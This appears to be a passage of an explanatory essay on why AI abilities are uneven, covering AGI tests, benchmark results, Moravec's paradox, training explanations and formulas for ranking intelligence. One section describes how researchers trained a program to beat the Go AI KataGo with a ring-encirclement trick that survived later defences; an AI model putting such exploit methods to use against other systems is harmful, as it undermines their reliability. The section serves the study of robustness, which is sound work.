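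| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, repeating a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories, a profile that would be a sign of a neurological disorder in a person.

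Newer models have since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-5, but the test's website still listed only those two in August 2026. Some of GPT-5's gaps have probably narrowed. It got no points for adapting to a rule it had to infer from being told "right" or "wrong", whereas the leading models of November 2026 did well on ARC-AGI-3's games, which also come without instructions. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-authored the test, gave a 50% chance that some system would score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later said that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

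Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents somebody who has mastered everything on the test, which is a higher standard than having a college degree. A typical person would score lower, so GPT-5's total of 57% doesn't mean that it had 57% of a typical person's intelligence. Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier tests of this kind for lacking robust comparisons with real people. Without such comparisons, nobody can say which of GPT-5's ten scores were below the human average.

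The marking scheme also understates the unevenness, because scores stop at 10 and so can show where a system does worse than people but not how far it exceeds them. GPT-5 could multiply numbers and produce text far faster than any person, but each of these skills earned at most one point, the same as a quick human would get.

### Does a notebook count as memory?

The zero for long-term memory is the most disputed score. Current models can take in a very long text at once, so users often paste in everything relevant at the start of each session. Others connect the model to a search tool or a store of notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength to make up for a weakness. They argue that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and fails on work that builds up over weeks, so they tested memory without external tools.

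*A Bad Definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the zero follows directly from that decision. It also argues that some real AGIs would fail this test because they would work around their weaknesses in the way the test forbids.

Both sides have a point, but they are asking different questions. A man with severe amnesia who writes everything down may keep all his appointments. His doctor would still say that his memory was damaged, while an employer might care only that he kept the appointments. Burnell and colleagues take the employer's view. They want to measure how well a system keeps track of information over time by any means, including its built-in tools. The same chatbot with a file of notes could get zero from one group and a respectable score from the other.

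The dispute also affects how far to trust the total score. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power, but they add the ten scores together, so a high score in one area can make up for a very low score in another. They admit that a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory would be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticizes the simple average and proposes another way of combining the scores.

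### Ten faculties and a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues also divide the mind into ten, but their list looks quite different. Eight of their faculties are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habit

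The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Mathematics and general knowledge fall under reasoning, problem solving and memory rather than having faculties of their own.

Researchers first give an AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty, and an outside party checks the results. They then give the same tasks to their sample of adults and plot where the system falls among them. A system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work, however well it did on the other nine.

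In March 2026 this was a plan, which Burnell and colleagues illustrated with three imaginary systems. They considered the existing tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition too patchy to use, and were working with universities on new ones. They also expected the list to need additions, since a profile built from human faculties leaves out abilities that AI systems already have and people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers.

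*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 freely downloadable language models on written versions of 13 classic psychology experiments and compared the results with the original human data. One was the n-back task, which involves judging whether each item in a series matches the one that came, say, two places earlier. People tend to wrongly report a match when an item matches one from a nearby position instead. The models shared this tendency, but they also wrongly reported matches far more often than people did for items that should not have been confusing.

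The models did even worse at judging whether their own answers were right, a weakness that accuracy scores alone would not have shown. Most models' confidence levels distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than people's do. When the models could bet on their answers, most placed the same bet every time, including some models that were usually right.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether the psychologists' categories fit the models. If "memory" is a real ability in a model, the model's results on some memory tasks should help to predict its results on others. They found that these categories had no reliable advantage over random groups of tasks. This is a problem for both ten-part lists, because a model's memory score may be a poor guide to its memory in general. However, the study didn't include the strongest commercial models, and with 13 tasks it could test each category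 in only a few ways.

### AI's best and worst results in late 2026

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test. The scores it lists for Astra include 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work done by typing commands. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

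The range of these scores, from 57.9% to 97.6%, is weak evidence of jaggedness because the benchmarks differ in difficulty. Almost nobody could solve a single problem from the top tier of FrontierMath, and a skilled programmer might do very well or very badly on Terminal-Bench. Without human scores, the percentages show how far Astra is from a perfect score on each test, but very little about where it differs from people.

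Results are more useful when they include some human comparison. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations from research in theoretical physics, and it got the right final answer to 49. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day, and Astra's answers cost less than $3 each on average. Several of its answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained errors. The experts did not take the same test, so we can't score them out of 50, but those errors suggest that they would have made some mistakes.

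AI has also proved things that no person had proved. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. This question about the limits of efficient calculation had been open since the late 1970s. Earlier that autumn, OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. Famous proofs are a selected sample, because we seldom hear about the problems AI tries and fails to solve. The physics test is better evidence of general reliability, because its 50 questions were fixed in advance.

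The Navier–Stokes proof also shows how a list of AI achievements can mislead by combining the work of different systems. A more capable model than GPT-6 Astra found the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalize and verify it. AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several have done. Combining every company's best results would make AI look less uneven than any system that people can use.

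AI agents do worse on the Remote Labor Index, which tests them on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) report that the best agent at the time produced work at least as good as the human professional's on 2.5% of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, the model that solved 98% of the physics problems.

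A human professional would also score below 100% on this index. If a second, equally skilled freelancer did the same projects, she would do some better and some worse than the first. Since ties count in her favour, she would score somewhat above 50%. Fable's 41.3% is therefore below the professional level, but much closer to it than it seems, while Astra's 21% is clearly below it.

AI systems have done worst at judging research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals in 92 comparisons. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November 2026. Two scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%.

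With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about nineteen times in twenty. That is too few pairs to conclude that the newer models are worse than the older one, or that GPT-6.2 Astra does worse than chance. But the results give no sign that this kind of judgement improved while the models' mathematics improved enormously. The models also scored well below people, who disagree among themselves often enough that 77% is about the best score one could expect.

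### What Mollick found when he used Claude Fable 5.2

Benchmarks leave out work that nobody has found a good way to score. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the entrepreneurship professor Mollick (2026) describes trying Claude Fable 5.2 on several such tasks before its release. He used a limited definition of AGI, which requires a system to match most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer and excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. He concluded that Fable "almost" met this definition, and called it "Jagged AGI".

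In one trial, Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. He could find no public instructions for doing this. Fable studied the code of the keyboard's two control apps and learned how to change the lights and detect movements of the knob and joystick. It then wrote six games, which worked the first time.

Mollick also told Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Mollick, who grades business plans for a living, would have been impressed to get this one from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. Fable estimated the chance of success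 at 20% to 40%. Mollick stopped the trial there, partly because he worried that customers would get poor value for their money. The trial therefore tested Fable's ability to plan a business but not to run one.

In 1941 the poet W. H. Auden taught a literature course at the University of Michigan with 6,000 pages of reading. Mollick asked Fable to recreate it in a fun way. Fable built a website covering the 35 major works on the reading list and annotated the poems with what Auden had written about them elsewhere. Mollick thought this would have taken people months. He checked the site himself and with other AI systems, and found no major errors.

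But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests. When Mollick asked for something beautiful, Fable produced a children's game about ringing bells. When asked to explain why the rhythm of an Auden poem mattered, it wrote confident interpretations that didn't take into account what Auden himself had said. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick had pointed it out, but it hadn't found any of them on its own.

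Mollick takes this as a sign that AI's weaknesses have shifted from simple mistakes and invented facts more towards taste and judgement. He isn't sure how much of the problem is the AI's fault. His instructions may have been vague, or his taste may just differ from Fable's. A human web designer given the same short brief might also have produced something he hated, and he had no human designer's work to compare it with.

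These are one man's impressions of a handful of tasks he picked himself, so they are weak evidence on their own, but they fit the benchmark results fairly well. Astra excelled at physics problems that were already stated precisely, while models did poorly when they had to decide which of two research proposals was worth pursuing.

### Uneven within a single task

A profile with ten scores, or a hundred, still gives one number for each ability. The same unevenness can reappear inside that number.

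*LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 versions of language models on 155 scientific questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. Each model kept suggesting new ideas for a question until one was incoherent or too similar to an earlier one. The best models had dozens of ideas for some questions and very few for others. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on the physics of solids and liquids and less well on nanoscience, while a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best at neuroscience and weaker at fundamental physics.

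The weaker models were more consistent, mostly because they produced few ideas about anything. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that averages three ideas can't fall as far below its average as one that averages thirty. Mathur and colleagues didn't test any people, so the study shows that the models were uneven but doesn't show whether they were more uneven than people. Scientists also have more to say about some questions than others.

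People who use AI may encounter this kind of unevenness more often than a model's average score suggests. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains why by treating all possible questions as points on a line. The AI gives correct answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between, and its estimates are worse in wider gaps. If one gap is 1 unit wide and another is 9, the average width is 5. But a random question falls in the wide gap nine times out of ten, so the average gap that a user encounters is 8.2 units wide. A user who knows only the AI's overall quality can't tell which gap a question is in.

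The board game Go offers an example of a hidden gap. Programs had been beating the best human players since 2016, and by the early 2020s anyone could download KataGo, a program far stronger than any professional. Researchers then trained another program solely to beat it. The new program played badly by normal standards but won nearly all its games against KataGo.

The attacking program's main trick was to let KataGo surround a small group of stones, then slowly surround KataGo's ring of stones. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it. One of the researchers, a good amateur player, learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help. The trick also worked against other leading Go programs.

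KataGo beat the professionals, the attacker beat KataGo, and ordinary amateurs could easily beat the attacker. Any ranking of these players by strength contradicts some of the results, even though Go is a single game with fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is not surprising that a single scale also fails for minds.

KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. Researchers also tried training a program through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and building one on a different type of neural network. The extra training helped against the attacks it covered. But new attackers trained to beat the defended programs again won most of their games, sometimes with a variation on the same ring. A human player who had lost a game that way would probably recognise the tactic the next time.

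KataGo is still "superhuman" judging by its results against people who play normally. But the label describes how well it usually plays, and a strong amateur who knows its weaknesses can still beat it.

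## Why are AI abilities uneven, and will the unevenness fade?

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. People now call this unevenness Moravec's paradox.

Moravec attributed the unevenness to evolution. Seeing and moving draw on about a billion years of refinement, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought". Reasoning feels harder to us than seeing because we are much worse at it.

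### Old skills and new ones

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) points out that a skill's age doesn't fully explain how hard it is for computers. Basic communication is old too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds the condition that getting better at the skill must have helped an animal leave more descendants. Better eyesight always did, whereas an animal gained little from communicating better if its companions were bad at it.

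Erdil also argues that evolution must have shaped how the brain learns rather than storing these skills as finished programs, because the human genome has only about 3 billion letters while the brain has about 100 trillion connections. If so, AI developers have to make up for worse learning methods with more data, which is easier to get for language than for plumbing.

Erdil argues that we misjudge which skills are hard because we go by how much people differ. Walking looks easy because nearly everyone does it about equally well, while mathematics looks hard because the best mathematicians achieve far more than typical ones. He therefore predicted in December 2024 that AI would take over much of mathematics, research and software engineering before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. His forecast about mathematics has held up well, since AI has proved theorems that mathematicians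 had failed to prove for decades.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test, he argues, would need a sample of all tasks, including many that researchers find boring. Some are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is, and others are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 25 are easy for both, 25 are hard for both, 25 are easy only for people and 25 are easy only for machines. Across all 100, how hard a task is for people doesn't predict how hard it is for machines. But if researchers ignore the 50 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task is easy for one and hard for the other.

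This objection undermines the claim that difficulty is reversed, but not the weaker claim that the machine's abilities would look very uneven to us. In the same example, the machine would still fail at 25 of the 50 tasks that people find easy.

Computer vision challenges the evolutionary explanation more directly. Sight is ancient and valuable, yet machines became much better at recognizing objects around 2012. Narayanan notes that most of the necessary ideas were older than Moravec's book; researchers mainly needed faster chips.

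Progress in robotics is also uneven. Narayanan wrote in January 2026 that driverless cars were much safer than human drivers, more than 15 years after the company Waymo began testing them on public roads. But driving is a fairly easy test of movement, because a driverless car doesn't need hands. In the same essay, he listed playing soccer as easy for people and hard for AI.

Moravec's explanation doesn't account well for differences among skills that are recent in evolutionary terms. Humans didn't evolve to prove theorems or compare research proposals, yet AI is excellent at proving theorems and poor at comparing proposals. The way developers train their models is a more likely cause.

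### What the training data leave out

A language model learns by imitating examples, so it may fail on anything the examples seldom contain. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) illustrates this with a small model trained on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The model was a GPT, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, and Bhatia trained it only on a million written examples, each a randomly scrambled board followed by the moves that solved it.

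The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards. It couldn't have memorized them, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from finished, it made a few wrong moves and lost by trying to move a stuck tile. It failed the same way on a board that was already solved. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

Only about one in three million randomly scrambled boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training set probably had no starting board that easy. Every solution in it passed through a board one move from the end, so the model had seen the final move a million times, but always after a long series of other moves. A child would normally start with the easy boards.

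Adding easy boards to the training data would presumably fix this failure. This is harder to do for a chatbot, because its developers don't know in advance which easy cases are missing.

AI may lack some abilities because people rarely write them down. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that text records what people produce but seldom the thinking behind it. For example, a finished program doesn't show when the programmer noticed a mistake and changed plan. The hidden abilities they list include monitoring one's own thinking, switching strategies, lifelong learning, finding new explanations, social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence.

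In one trial, the researchers asked leading models of late 2025 to build a web page with three chess positions, each winnable in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code but often included impossible positions, which they could have caught by using existing chess software. When the researchers pointed out its failures to one coding agent, it kept using the same strategy.

Mineault and colleagues also examined 37 benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had used to launch models. Hardly any tested the hidden abilities, so developers could easily overlook weaknesses in them. This finding is a little circular, because the researchers borrowed a list that had already classed these abilities as "rarely explored" in AI.

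Mineault and colleagues also compared how success rates fall as tasks get longer. If a worker completes half the tasks of a certain length, and a fatal mistake is equally likely at every moment, the worker will complete only about 0.1% of tasks ten times as long. The curve they fitted to models since GPT-4 implies about 4%, and their curve for people implies about 20%. They think people do better because people notice and repair their mistakes. The length of task that models complete half the time rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, but the shape of the curve hardly changed.

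The human curve could instead reflect differences in skill between people. If some had the right skills for a task and others didn't, the skilled ones would keep succeeding on long tasks even if nobody was good at repairing mistakes. By the same figures, people completed about a fifth of 16-hour tasks and Mythos completed half, so the curve's shape doesn't determine which is ahead.

### Training on answers a computer can check

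After a model has learned from text, companies train it further by trial and error. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described this as the major new stage of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The method suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer quickly. Narayanan points out that no program can immediately and accurately judge millions of legal arguments. Programs can't reliably judge taste either. In late 2026, AI systems write superb proofs but judge research proposals poorly, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

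In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) turn the idea into a general theory. They treat training as a limited resource divided among abilities, much as a student divides study time among school subjects. Practice in one ability can also help another if the two overlap. Their theory predicts that a larger model trained towards the same narrow goal will still be uneven, but that adding goals for neglected abilities should make it less so.

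They haven't tested these predictions. Morris and colleagues likewise suggest that training on checkable answers may increase jaggedness, but they haven't measured the effect. AI's current strengths fit this explanation, but that is only a correlation, and companies may have worked hardest on mathematics and programming because they value those skills. Researchers could test the explanation better by training two copies of one model, only one of them on checkable problems, and comparing their abilities across tasks.

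### Learning that doesn't last

Most models stop learning when their training ends. They can use notes to carry facts from one task to the next, but a month of work at a company doesn't change the model itself. *The Shape of AI* describes this inability to keep learning as a major source of unevenness. It argues that AI might become superhuman in some areas without ever quite doing everything people do.

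Forgetting makes other weaknesses last longer. People are also uneven when they start a new job, but they learn from their mistakes what to practise. An employee who keeps confusing two clients will usually stop after a few complaints, while a model may continue until its developer retrains it or somebody adds a note to its instructions. Notes work well for facts like this, but they help much less with skills that take practice, such as playing the violin.

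### Gans's model of the gaps

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans, shows that an AI's abilities could be uneven even if its training favoured no subject. In the model, questions lie along a line, and the AI knows the right answers only at random points. The right answer changes along the line in a random walk, so the closer two questions are, the more similar their answers tend to be.

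For a question between two known points, the AI draws a straight line from one known answer to the other and reads off its guess. No other method would do better on average with the same knowledge. The expected squared error of the guess is

error = (distance to the left point × distance to the right point) ÷ width of the gap

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. Its average over the gap is one sixth of the gap's width.

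If there is one known point per unit of the line, the average gap is 1 unit wide. But wide gaps contain more questions than narrow ones, so a question falls, on average, in a gap 2 units wide. The average error for a user is therefore 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.33. Someone who judged the AI by its average gap would expect half that error.

Gans models scaling (more data and computing power) as adding known points. Doubling the number of points halves the average error. But the average question still falls in a gap twice as wide as the average gap, so errors remain just as uneven relative to their average size. Gans uses this to explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise.

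Serious failures can still become rare. Suppose the AI's answer is useless whenever the gap between known points is more than 2 units wide. With one known point per unit, this happens for 41% of questions, compared with 9% for two points and 0.3% for four. An AI could remain just as jagged in Gans's sense while becoming reliable enough for most purposes.

The result also depends on the known points being placed randomly. If they were evenly spaced, the same number of points would halve the average error. A developer who finds wide gaps and fills them can therefore make an AI both more even and more accurate. Another remedy is to tell users how reliable each answer is, so that they can use the AI only where the gaps are narrow. An AI too unreliable to trust blindly would then still be worth having.

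In Gans's model, new knowledge never makes the expected error larger on any question. Real training can damage what a network already does well.

### Knowing something without using it

Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained small networks on an artificial game so simple that he could calculate every correct answer. In each round, the network receives a board with four weights in five slots. The lower layer of the task is to work out the total in each slot, and the upper layer is to predict whether the first slot's total on the next board will be low, medium or high.

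The prediction depends on a hidden switch. A high total in the first slot turns the switch on, a low total turns it off, and a middling total leaves it alone. When the switch is off, the next total is low half the time and high a quarter of the time. When it is on, these chances swap. A good network therefore has to classify the first slot's total correctly and store the switch's position, but it can ignore the other four slots.

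Tsiokos trained networks only to predict, without telling them the totals. Their average error was less than a thirtieth of his pass mark. But on sequences he built to test them, their worst predictions were about as far off as if they had the switch in the wrong position.

He then used a simple classifier to identify the totals from the networks' internal activity. It identified the first slot's total on 97% to 98% of boards, but the other slots' totals on only 5% to 10%, down from about 30% before training. The networks had learned the lower layer unevenly, keeping mainly the information needed for the prediction.

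Even the useful part was unreliable near the boundaries between low, middling and high totals. Three later networks misclassified 473 boards, and 433 of those had a total within one unit of a boundary. Only about 4% of all boards are that close to one.

Tsiokos next changed one thing at a time while keeping the training data the same:

- Some networks had learned to output the totals, but the part that made predictions didn't receive them. Connecting the two cut the errors across three runs from 1,693 to 199.
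- Networks that received the exact totals as fractions misclassified 448 boards in three runs. Networks that received a separate signal for each possible total misclassified 2.
- One component computed the totals perfectly at first. After a single further training step aimed only at prediction, it was right in 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 cases in three runs. A training method with much smaller steps did far less damage.

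Gaps in the data can't explain these differences, because a network can contain the right information and still fail. The information may not affect the prediction, may be in a form that is hard to use, or may have been damaged by later training.

The networks had only about 40,000 adjustable values, and Tsiokos ran each version three times, so nobody knows how much of this applies to a commercial model. He also tried to explain the networks' failures on 42 sequences and couldn't for 19 of them. But the experiment shows that unevenness can have several causes even in a tiny network with a simple task.

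### Uneven by whose standard?

Part of the unevenness comes from measuring AI against humans. Morris and colleagues call this unevenness, or jaggedness, "inherently anthropocentric" because it measures how far an AI's profile of abilities differs from ours. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to judging AI or animals by the tasks people favour. They also point out that people fall for optical illusions, yet nobody takes this as evidence that we lack general intelligence.

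Human abilities also look uneven when we measure them against a machine or another animal. People are much worse than a pocket calculator at arithmetic but much better at everything else. They are much worse than bats at catching moths by sonar but much better at algebra. Jaggedness is a difference between two sets of abilities, so it is the same whichever one we use as the standard.

People may also hide how uneven their abilities are. MBI Deep Dives' *The Jagged Intelligence of Humans* suggests that people avoid subjects where they might reveal their ignorance. A chatbot usually answers whatever anyone asks, so its weaknesses are easier to find.

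The human yardstick can explain why we notice that AI is better at proofs than at taste, but not why Bhatia's model failed on a board one move from finished when it had solved boards that needed dozens. The number of moves a board needs doesn't depend on what people find easy. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that in people, one skill often predicts similar skills, but AI can do very well on one problem and fail on another much like it. The general factor in AI scores doesn't contradict this, because it describes how average scores vary between models, not how one model does on similar problems.

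### Will AI become more even?

The unevenness might fade, because most of its causes have possible remedies. Developers can add missing examples to the training data, set goals for neglected abilities and connect models to tools that check their work. Mineault and colleagues propose training on records of how people think, such as eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain activity, and suggest about 500 hours of data as a first milestone. Lasting memory would let a system work on its own weaknesses. Morris and colleagues expect the unevenness to last, but accept that a sufficiently advanced AI might teach itself whatever abilities it lacked.

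If this is right, weaknesses should disappear sooner after people discover them, and models should improve even at tasks nobody trained them to do. Testers would eventually struggle to find any task that ordinary people do better than models. The rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 fits this view, although developers knew about the test and could prepare their models for it.

The argument that the unevenness will last starts from differences in how people and AI develop. In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy writes that developers are "summoning ghosts" rather than growing animals, because AI and animals differ in their networks, their data and above all the pressures that shape them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as the underlying designs differ. In a remark quoted in The Yale Review, Ilya Sutskever, who like Karpathy co-founded OpenAI, said that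 models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental.

If this view is right, fixing one failure will leave similar ones. This happened with Go programs, when developers defended them against one trick and new attackers found others. AI would always do some things badly, though those things would change over time. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner similarly says that models keep getting better yet keep failing in confusing places.

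A different design doesn't guarantee that people will stay ahead at anything, though. A calculator works very differently from a brain, and nobody can beat it at long division. The difference in design is better evidence that AI will stay different from us than that it will stay worse at some things.

People who expect AI's weaknesses to disappear and people who expect its profile of abilities to remain strange could both be right. Suppose an AI is 3 standard deviations above the human average at mathematics and 1 below it at judging research. Its score on Morris and colleagues' jaggedness index is 2. Years later, it is 9 above average at mathematics and 1 above at judging research. It is no longer worse than the average person at either, but its index has doubled to 4. If we cap each lead at 3, as they suggest, the index instead falls from 2 to 1.

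So far, there is stronger evidence that AI's weaknesses are disappearing than that its profile of abilities is becoming humanlike. Agents have become far better at freelance projects within a year, while AI's lead in mathematics has also grown. But newer models have shown no sign of improvement at judging research. Most of the evidence also comes from tests that developers can see and tailor their models to. A new random sample of everyday tasks each year, of the kind Narayanan's objection calls for, would provide a fairer test. If the share of these tasks that ordinary people do better than the best AI kept falling towards zero, that would show the weaknesses were disappearing.

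## Can any formula rank all minds from less to more intelligent?

Ranking two minds is easy when one is at least as good as the other at everything. On the ten-part test in *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven abilities and the same on the other three. We can therefore rank GPT-5 higher without deciding how much each ability matters, because no weighting would put it behind GPT-4.

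One mind rarely outscores an unlike mind on every ability. If the ten abilities were unrelated and each mind had an even chance of winning on each, one would dominate the other in only about one pair in 500. New AI models dominate older ones more often because they tend to improve at many things at once. Dividing the abilities more finely makes dominance rarer, since a model that leads in mathematics overall may still be behind in geometry. To rank the remaining pairs, somebody has to choose a rule for combining many scores into one.

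### The rule decides the result

The table applies four rules to the same scores. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The last column shows an imaginary system that scores 5 out of 10 on everything.

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Imaginary even system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27% | 57% | 50% |
| Median | 25% | 50% | 50% |
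| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 0% | 50% |

GPT-5 beats the even system by the mean, ties with it by the median and loses badly by the other two rules. Those two rules also erase its lead over GPT-4, because both models score zero for storing long-term memories. If GPT-5 scored 1 point for memory storage instead of 0, its mean would rise from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would rise from 0% to 49%.

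The best rule for combining scores depends on the work as well as the mind, because strengths can make up for weaknesses in some jobs but not in others. A quiz player who knows everything about history and nothing about sport is very useful, because a teammate can answer the sports questions, so an average of the player's scores works well. A pilot who navigates superbly but can't land is no use, so the lowest score is the better measure for pilots.

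The test also gives at most 10 points per ability, so it has no superhuman tier. This is reasonable for a test of human-level AI, but it means that an AGI and an ASI could both score 100%.

If we remove the limit, a huge lead in one ability can dominate the average, so somebody has to decide how much that lead should count. Suppose we score each ability by how many times better than an adult the system is. A calculator that does arithmetic a million times faster than an adult, and can do nothing else, would average 100,000 across ten abilities, compared with 1 for an adult.

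### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing a list of abilities by including every possible task. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence, looked for what these had in common, and concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal or a program. Memory and reasoning count only to the extent that they help the agent achieve its goals, so abilities that no human has can count too.

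A formula that scores agents across all possible tasks can't give every task equal weight, because then all agents would tie. Suppose an agent sees the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and must guess the next digit. For every world where the pattern continues, there is another where it breaks. Averaged over all these worlds, a clever guesser does no better than someone tossing a coin. Mathematicians call results of this kind "no free lunch" theorems.

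Legg and Hutter therefore gave simpler environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- **π** (pi) is the agent, described by what it would do in every situation.
- **μ** (mu) is one environment. It receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards.
- **Σ_μ** means adding up the results for every environment that a computer program could produce.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
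- **K(μ)** is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the agent's final score.

The agent learns what its goal is from rewards. Legg and Hutter didn't want to assume that agents understand language, since explaining a task in words doesn't work well even with a dog.

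An environment that needs a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits. The weights shrink so fast that the total stays finite, even though there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That objection has merit because the razor is advice about what to believe, while the formula also uses it to set how much each task counts. Running a hospital would take a very long program to describe, so it would count for almost nothing. In the formula's defence, a short description can still produce a hard problem, such as Go, whose rules fit on a page.

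AIXI, an imaginary agent that considers every computable world consistent with what it has seen and plans accordingly, would get the highest possible score. Nobody can build it. Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can always find the shortest description of an environment. Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the formula into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

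Even AIXI isn't the best agent in every environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says you wouldn't want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start out knowing nothing about roads, while Google's driving software has that knowledge built in. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, reply that a fair comparison would give AIXI the same training data. A specialist might still do better on a particular set of tests, but AIXI would eventually outperform it as the set grew broader. They use the formula only loosely, to support the idea that intelligence forms a continuum from AGI through ASI to AIXI.

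### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. If a language has a built-in command for chess, a chess environment has a very short description. Anyone using the formula therefore has to choose a language, or "reference machine", first.

Suppose one language describes chess in 2 bits and poker in 5, and another describes chess in 5 bits and poker in 2. Agent P earns rewards of 0.9 at chess and 0.1 at poker, while agent Q earns 0.1 at chess and 0.9 at poker. If these are the only two environments, P scores about 0.23 in the first language and Q about 0.05. In the second language, their scores swap.

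For some purposes, the choice of language hardly matters. An interpreter program can translate one language into another, so switching languages changes the length of every description by no more than a fixed amount. For an agent that only makes predictions, this adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. But Legg and Hutter's formula uses length as an exponent, so a 20-bit interpreter could change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

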